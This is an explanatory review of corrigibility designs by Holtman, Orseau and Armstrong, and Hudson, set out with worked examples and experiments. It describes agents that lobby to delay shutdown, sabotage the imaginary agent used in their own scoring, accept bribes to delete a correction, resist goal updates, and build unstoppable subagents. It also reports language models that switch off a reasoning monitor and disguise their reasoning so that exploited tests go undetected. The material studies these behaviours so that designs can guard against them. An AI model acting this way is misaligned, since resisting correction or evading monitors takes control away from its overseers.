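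|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| The agent altered the function so that it will build petrol cars | −40 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| The equipment for electric cars broke | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If the agent alters its own function, it loses 60, because the imaginary agent would still have built electric cars and the debit stays at 20. The debit that Soares and colleagues use follows the actual agent, so it would fall to −40 and the total would stay at 40. Holtman's debit does adjust for broken equipment, because the imaginary agent lives in the same world and has the same equipment. Holtman's agent therefore protects its future goal but not the tools it will need to pursue it.

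### The sixth requirement

To deal with the tools, Holtman added a sixth requirement. The agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators (the devices it acts with) it will need for minimally successful shutdown behavior. He met this requirement with a penalty of 10,000 that applies if the value of the electric-car function falls below 5, and he used the same penalty again in 2020. The penalty also applies in the imaginary future that determines the agent's credit, so the agent can't escape it by changing when people press the button.

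The penalty also affects which subagents the agent builds. In another simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line that makes only petrol cars, controlled by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. Both versions cost the same. The agent is indifferent between them without the penalty, but with the penalty it builds the line that can stop. After a press, an unstoppable line would lose 20 per step and the main line would earn at most 10, so the value of the electric-car function would be below the threshold.

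Holtman also tried multiplying the whole correction by 0.9 instead of adding a penalty. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's ε, this gives the agent a small interest in what happens after the change. The agent built the stoppable line but also lobbied to postpone the press.

Neither method covers a subagent that makes only petrol engines. The electric-car function counts finished cars, so the agent loses nothing if the engine line keeps running. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop and redirect, because they will be unsure which subgoals they'll need later. He also suggests that society could make stoppable components cheaper than unstoppable ones. Penalising every unstoppable subagent would require exact definitions of "subagent" and "stopped", which can be hard to give. In one of his examples, the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines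 for the agent's cars. After the button is pressed, the agent can end the subsidy, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman claims that his agent meets all six requirements under stated conditions, but his proofs cover only the first and the fifth. For the fourth, he assumes that the agent's natural preference for controllable subagents will be strong enough.

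The second and third depend on the physical design of the button. In his simulations, the agent left the button alone if pressing or disabling it would reduce that step's output by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if doing so would raise output by 1%. He proposes that a control center regularly send the agent signed messages permitting it to keep using its normal reward function. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press. The agent already protects the program that checks the messages, and forging them would require stealing or cracking a secret key, which designers can make very difficult.

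### Sabotage that only the imaginary agent suffers

An intact imaginary agent in the debit protects the reward function, but the real agent can also exploit it. Holtman found that he couldn't complete his proof without assuming that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function is in the agent's computer. He then asked whether an agent could make this assumption false, and found that it could.

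The agent builds a device that reads the reward function in its computer and halts electric car production if it finds only the electric-car function there. The real agent's computer holds the full function, which covers both periods and the correction, so the device doesn't halt its production. But the imaginary agent in the debit has only the electric-car function, so the device stops it from producing anything. In the example with two steps left, the debit falls from 20 to 0, and the real agent's total rises from 40 to 20 + 40 − 0 = 60. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage. In his simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier press, because discounting makes an earlier profit worth more.

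Designers could shield the computer and surround it with noise so that no device can read it. But an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might build a detector that could never work, because it would expect to gain as long as the device worked in its imagination. Holtman preferred to change the imaginary agent. In the revised correction, its computer holds the same full function as the real agent's, but the imaginary agent acts on only the relevant part of that function, so the device has nothing to detect.

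### Hostile worlds

Holtman's proofs also assume that the agent can keep its reward function intact. He uses two imaginary animals to show what happens if it can't. One of them, the Unstoppable Weasel, gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring, and no design can be corrigible in a world that contains it.

The Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the press. If it knows the Cat is coming, it may start lobbying before it takes the bribe, to put its future self where its actions will score best by the agent's present function.

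With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses a bribe of 5,004 cars but accepts one of 5,006. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty raises the bribe needed by 5,000 cars.

A large penalty may lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its computer from very unlikely dangers, such as giant meteorites. It also makes the agent easy to blackmail. Suppose somebody threatens to alter its reward function unless it hands over two cars, and giving them up is a loss of 4. Ignoring discounting, the agent should hand them over if it thinks the chance that the person will carry out the threat is more than 4 in 10,000.

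The same protection works against programmers who want to improve the correction. Suppose an agent with Holtman's original correction is already running and can build the sabotage device. It would lose the extra 20 under the revised correction, so it would resist the update. In the simulations where the agent could rewrite its reward function, it tolerated only rewrites that wouldn't affect what it did.

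## Can an agent accept repeated updates without a running balance?

An agent that isn't compensated for a change has no compensation rule to defend. Orseau and Armstrong's design in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) lets people override an agent's behavior without changing its reward. Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation (October 2025, revised August 2026) lets people replace the whole goal of an agent that looks only one step ahead. Neither design keeps a record of earlier changes.

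### Overriding the agent without changing its reward

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. Trips outside are therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers still consider the outdoor work more important.

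The robot learns this because it treats the shutdown as part of the task, like an obstacle on the path. Orseau and Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h), a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the history h calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal
- θₜ, an upper limit on the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t
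- π_INT, the policy the agent follows during an interruption, such as backing away from a cliff

If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it takes action a after history h is

θₜI(h) · π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a|h)

With θₜ = 0.9 and I(h) = 1, the agent follows π_INT nine times in ten and its own policy otherwise. Both θ and I are part of the agent, and they describe how likely it is to switch policies once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely anybody is to press it.

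Armstrong's overview *All the indifference designs* contrasts the interruption scheme with his own rule, which changes the utility function and assumes the agent will always maximise it. Under the interruption scheme, the agent should learn to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

### Why some interruptions have to fail

An agent that learns by trial and error has to keep trying every action in every state, or some of its estimates may stay wrong. If interruptions always took effect near a cliff, the agent might never learn what its own actions do there. The limit θₜ therefore starts below 1, but Orseau and Armstrong require it to approach 1 over time because people also want the button to work.

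In one of their schedules, the agent takes a random action on its nth visit to a state with probability 1/√n, and an interruption fails with the same probability. After 10,000 visits, both probabilities are one in a hundred. The chance that the agent explores without being interrupted is their product, 1/n, which is one in 10,000 at that point. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent is guaranteed to try every action infinitely often. If interruptions failed with probability 1/n instead, the product would be 1/n^1.5, whose sum is finite. The agent might then try some action a few times, get a misleading result and never try it again.

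### Why Q-learning tolerates interruptions and Sarsa avoids them

Q-learning and a related method, Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After an action earns r and leads to state s′, both methods move the estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

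Q-learning estimates what the agent could achieve with the best behavior from s′ onwards, even if the agent then does something else. Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including anything it does during interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a world with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, a gives 1 and b gives 0, but an interruption forces the agent to take b. Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

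If interruptions take effect at least half the time, entering the second state earns 1 at once and an average of at most 0.5 on the next step. Even if the agent earned 1 on every later step, the total would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Since this is less than 1.8, Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still values a at 2, compared with 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for taking b once and then behaving optimally, so it keeps entering the second state no matter how often people interrupt it there.

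Sarsa needs only a small change to learn the same values with interruptions as without them. When an interruption forces an action, the modified version updates using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

For Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong prove what they call strong safe interruptibility. This means that the difference in value between the agent's own policy and the best policy from the same point, measured at each step without any further interruptions, shrinks to zero with probability one. The proofs cover worlds with a finite number of states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. They give no bound on how long the learning takes. An agent with bad estimates early in learning might still disable its button, and in the real world that could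 be irreversible.

Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that can learn to act in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. For this agent they prove only a weaker property, that the average difference over time goes to zero. The agent may still lapse, provided its lapses become rare enough. They let interruptions fail with a probability of 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps. Somebody who holds the button down gets a new draw at every step, so the chance of two failures in a row is then about 0.5%. To get the failure rate this low, they had to make the agent explore more often than it did in its original design. The original design would have required a rate of 1/log(log t), or about 38% after a million steps.

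Orseau and Armstrong don't solve the problem of scheduled interruptions. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, they will want it to put down what it is carrying first, but a safely interruptible agent plans as if the interruption won't happen. They think this may need a completely different solution. Their scheme also doesn't give the agent a new goal. People can impose another policy for as long as they like, but the agent keeps learning how to earn its original reward.

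### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In Hudson's design, people can replace the reward function itself. A goal G consists of a reward function R and a discount factor γ, and an update is any change of goal that arrives through a designated channel, including a change to a goal of shutting down. The transformation turns G into a new goal, G_C, as follows:

1. Every action a comes in two versions. With a₀, the agent refuses any update that arrives during the step, and with a₁ it accepts. Refusing costs nothing.
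2. Before acting, the agent predicts how much discounted reward it would collect under G if it took a₀ and continued to pursue G. This prediction is Q_G(s, a₀).
3. The agent receives the prediction as its reward for the step, whether it refuses or accepts.
4. If it accepts, it also receives a small bonus, δ.
5. The discount factor of G_C is zero, so rewards from later steps have no weight in the agent's choice.

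The reward for a step is therefore

R_C(s, a₀) = Q_G(s, a₀)

R_C(s, a₁) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ

If the agent looked one step ahead but couldn't refuse updates, its prediction would be higher for actions that prevent them, so it would still use resources to prevent them. Once it can refuse without losing anything, it has no reason to use resources on prevention, but it would then simply refuse. The third step therefore removes the benefit of refusing, and the bonus makes the agent prefer to accept. The agent receives the bonus even if no update arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

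An update might also improve the agent's abilities, so that accepting it would serve G better than refusing it. For such cases, Hudson suggests using the larger of the two predictions as the reward for both versions.

### A gridworld with two shutdown tiles

In Hudson's first experiment, an agent moves around a grid and receives a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. On the way it has to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile is a designated channel, so the agent can refuse its signal, but it can't refuse the other tile's. Each tile has a button that disables it. Hudson wants the agent to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the designated one.

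The following calculation uses Hudson's figures for the reward, discount, shutdown probability and bonus of 8. The distances, 10 steps to the goal plus 4 for each button, are made up. The agent here chooses a whole route at once, which keeps the arithmetic short, although the real agent chooses step by step. The first two columns of numbers are values under the original goal.

| Buttons pressed | Value if it accepts | Value if it refuses | Transformed reward for refusing | Transformed reward for accepting |
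|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 9.92 |
| Undesignated tile only | 1.56 | 15.61 | 15.61 | 23.61 |
| Designated tile only | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 9.56 |
| Both | 12.71 | 12.71 | 12.71 | 20.71 |

An agent with the original goal and no way to refuse presses both buttons, because 12.71 is the highest value in the first column. If it can refuse, it leaves the designated tile alone and refuses the signal, for a value of 15.61. With the transformed goal, it takes the same route but accepts the signal, for a reward of 23.61. It then has a 90% chance of shutting down on the designated tile.

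### What Theorem 3.1 guarantees

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if signals through the designated channel did not change its goal in some states. This must hold for any choice of those states. An agent with such a goal therefore never chooses an action in order to prevent a proper update, though it may still resist changes made in other ways.

The transformation makes every basic goal corrigible (Theorem 3.1). A goal is basic if its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. The proof follows from the reward formula, where updates appear only through Q_G(s, a₀), in which the agent refuses them. A world in which updates had no effect would give the same predictions and therefore the same best actions.

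The theorem's other half concerns performance and requires Condition 1. This condition says that, given the state of the outside world and the agent's action, the agent's goal must not affect the probabilities of what happens next, except for what happens to the goal itself. The transformed agent can then behave exactly as the original would, except that it accepts updates, and it collects the same expected reward under G until the first update signal. Hudson thinks violations of the condition will mostly favor the transformed agent, because people are more willing to cooperate with a machine they can correct. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal would achieve more by the standard of G in a world where G persisted.

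### Why no balance accumulates

In the earlier chain of three goals, Armstrong's rule compensated the agent for a fall from 12 to 8 at the first change. If Hudson's agent has a bonus of 1, its best action earns 13 before that change and 9 after it, and the agent receives no compensation for the difference. It chose its last action under u₀ only for that step's reward, and by the time the reward falls, it is pursuing u₁. Even after fifty changes, the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the current goal and the action.

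Biased predictions can accumulate in a running balance, but not in Hudson's agent, because it never adds up predictions from different times. If it undervalues all its options by 1, its choice stays the same. An error that affects some actions more than others can still mislead it.

Programmers have to transform each new goal before installing it. If they install an ordinary u₁, the agent will accept it and then have every reason to resist u₂. They can also use the designated channel to change δ or replace the transformation. The agent has no top rule to defend, because it has no stake in its later rewards.

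### Agents that create other agents

An agent could comply with every update and still build a successor that doesn't. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible.

To construct such a goal, Hudson extends the free refusal to all the agent's descendants, so an update to any of them needs the consent of every ancestor still operating. Hudson again defines the reward as if the agent refuses all these updates, and the bonus again leads it to accept them. The agent therefore values an obedient helper as if nobody would ever change the helper's goal. Hudson also penalizes any action that creates an agent without the property, by more than the difference between the best and worst possible values of Q_G.

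Suppose an obedient helper is worth 100 to the agent if people never update it, but only 60 if they may. A disobedient helper is worth 102 because it takes fewer resources to build. The veto raises the obedient helper's value from 60 to 100, which is still less than 102. If the worst option is worth 0, a penalty of 103 lowers the disobedient helper's value to −1, so the agent builds the obedient helper.

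Theorem 3.6 establishes recursive corrigibility and, under Condition 1, equal performance. But the theorem measures performance by the goal that includes the penalty. The agent in the example loses 2 when measured by its original goal. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's informal account of the design, acknowledges a slight loss of this kind.

The result also assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't give a general definition of creating an agent, and suggests that for now the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals. Hudson also doubts whether the requirement not to create such agents belongs to corrigibility. People don't want a corrigible agent to start a nuclear war either, and a general method for avoiding irreversible acts might deal with both.

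### Changing its own goal or predictions

Hudson says a goal gives an incentive for goal tampering if some action is best only because it might change the agent's goal to one that leads to better results. To test for this, Hudson caps the value of every outcome at what it would be if the agent still had its original goal. If the cap changes which actions are best, the goal gives an incentive for tampering.

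The transformed goal passes the test because the reward can arrive before the agent has a chance to change its goal. The reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the designers can deliver it after the agent has chosen but before it acts. Any change the agent then makes to its goal comes too late to affect that reward, and the transformed goal gives no weight to later rewards. Theorem 4.1 extends this, under Condition 1, to an agent that has mistakenly learned from training to value the reward signal itself.

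The timing also removes the incentive to adopt a biased estimator, because Hudson's agent is rewarded according to the estimator it already has. That incentive led Armstrong to propose double indifference. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that feeds false inputs to whatever calculates its reward. It also rules out only changing the goal for gain, not protecting the goal from change.

Hudson uses the same timing to show that the agent lets people override an action partway through, which goes beyond accepting an update at the end of a step. This matters if somebody needs to stop a dangerous action in progress.

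### The gridworld experiments

Hudson trained five kinds of agent on the grid with two shutdown tiles. One had the transformed goal and one was a standard learner. Two received a reward for shutting down through the designated channel, 2 for one agent and 128 for the other, and the last couldn't refuse a designated signal. All were small neural networks that first practised good routes and then trained for 1,024 episodes. Hudson repeated the training 64 times and tested each agent with different tiles active.

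| Agent | Accepted shutdown, both tiles active | Accepted shutdown, only designated tile active | Reached the goal, only undesignated tile active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 92% | 100% |
| Standard | 6% | 8% | 98% |
| Reward of 2 for shutdown | 6% | 8% | 97% |
| Reward of 128 for shutdown | 9% | 9% | 98% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% | 63% |

The designated tile sends its signal only 90% of the time, so the transformed agent accepted about as many shutdowns as it could. The agent that couldn't refuse still had a reason to avoid the signal, and it often disabled the designated tile instead, in 63% of runs with both tiles active and 80% with only that tile active.

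In the other gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, there is a 90% chance that people send an update. An agent that accepts the update will then collect only ripe fruit. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit whether or not it was supervised, and to accept any update. Over 32 training runs, the transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for the standard agent. The agent that couldn't refuse avoided supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked about 0.3 per episode, compared with 7.8 for the standard agent.

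A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, with an acceptance rate of 96%, but the rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. An agent given this reward also often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went looking for a supervised one because, unlike the transformed agent, it had a reason to bring about the update.

### The test on language models

For the 2026 version, Hudson tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding problems from ImpossibleBench. No correct program can pass this benchmark's tests, so a model can pass only by exploiting them. In the prompt, Hudson instructed the models to do this and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. Hudson measured how often the models switched the monitor off when given the option,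 and how often they tried to disguise their reasoning. Another model, Qwen3.5-122B, acted as the monitor and judged the reasoning.

The models switched the monitor off in 73% of cases on average when given the ordinary goal of passing the tests undetected, and in 1% when the prompt described a transformed version of that goal. The rate fell from 87.5% to 3.1% for Kimi-K2.5, from 32.8% to zero for GPT-OSS-120B and from 100% to zero for GLM-5-Turbo. Attempts to disguise reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1% on average, and nearly all of them came from Kimi-K2.5. The models still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, as they should have under the transformed goal, which changes how an agent responds to correction but not what it tries to achieve.

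The result is weaker evidence for the transformation than these rates suggest, because Hudson didn't train the models on the transformed reward. The prompt told them to act as though they would switch the monitor off, but not to do it. The experiment therefore shows that the models can follow this instruction, but not whether training on the transformed reward would give a model the same motives. Hudson expects training to instill the behavior more robustly and proposes experiments to test this.

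### What the design depends on

The agent has to predict accurately what would happen if it refused. In the grid example, if the agent puts the chance that a refusal fails above about 21%, the route past the designated tile looks worse to it than the detour to disable the tile, and it presses both buttons. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* suggests predicting the reward on the condition that the refusal succeeds. This condition is much less extreme than Armstrong's blocked change, because refusals would almost always succeed.

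But the agent must sometimes really refuse an update to learn what follows a refusal. Hudson conjectures that the frequency of real refusals could fall to zero over time, and thinks that people could get an important update through by repeating it if the chance of refusal were independent each time. Orseau and Armstrong likewise need some interruptions to fail while their agent is learning. A reader of the post objected that estimating these values means running an incorrigible learner for many steps, which seemed feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would shorten the process and that the danger applies to training powerful AI in general.

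Refusal must also have no later consequences. Suppose people respond to every refused shutdown by carrying the agent away. In the grid example, this would lower the value of refusing at the designated tile from 15.61 to at most 1.56, so the agent would press both buttons for a reward of 20.71. Its goal would still satisfy Hudson's definition of corrigibility, because making accepted updates harmless wouldn't change its choice. The agent would be avoiding the reaction to a refusal it never intended to make, much as Holtman's agent lobbies to delay an attack it only imagines.

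Another gap is that an agent may be able to prevent updates without losing anything. If the designated tile's button were directly on the agent's route, the agent would lose nothing by pressing it and would have no preference about whether to do so. Hudson therefore wants designers to ensure that the agent loses something if it disrupts the update channel. An agent may also damage the channel as a side effect of doing something useful, so Hudson suggests separate incentives for cautious behavior.

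The transformation can't make a goal fully corrigible if the goal directly rewards the agent for keeping it. For example, an agent that gets a reward for each day it keeps its present goal doesn't have a basic goal, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply. The transformation removes the agent's instrumental reasons to resist updates, but not the value the agent places directly on keeping the goal.

Finally, the agent must judge an action only by what the action causes. If it instead reasons that its earlier selves chose the same way it does now, it could invest in its later rewards because its earlier selves must have done the same for it. It would then behave as if it cared about the future. The reader of the post pointed out that language models can adopt other ways of reasoning about decisions. Hudson proposed training them to reason causally, but worried that this wouldn't be robust.

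### Does the agent have to be outside the modelled world?

Hudson claims to be the first to specify goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Hudson criticises Armstrong's indifference because it encourages an agent to manipulate its beliefs and neglects any agents that the agent creates. Hudson also objects that the off-switch game assumes the machine already wants what its human wants, and that Orseau and Armstrong's method works only if the modelled world excludes the agent and the shutdown signals.

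The last criticism is partly right. Orseau and Armstrong's agent can observe the signal, since I(h) depends on the history, which can include an operator's message. But their model treats the override as a choice the agent makes, not as an event in the world. If somebody cuts the robot's power instead, Q-learning learns to avoid the action that led to a state with no reward. An agent that understood how it was built would know that it won't choose some of its future actions, and the proofs don't cover an agent that plans with this knowledge.

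The criticism doesn't hold for all earlier work, because Holtman's 2019 model already has the reward function inside the world. Holtman's proofs do assume that the world behaves the same way whichever reward function the computer holds. Hudson's proof of corrigibility is a real advance because it doesn't need an assumption like this. Hudson makes a similar assumption, Condition 1, only for the results on performance and tampering. Hudson still has to restrict which reward functions are possible, because the state includes the reward function, and a function that took the whole state as input would have to take itself as input.

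Hudson's experiments don't test this advantage. The gridworld agents see a map and the state of the tiles, but not their own networks or reward functions, and they have no action that could alter either. Q-learning with Orseau and Armstrong's scheme might have handled the shutdown grid just as well, but Hudson didn't include it in the comparison.
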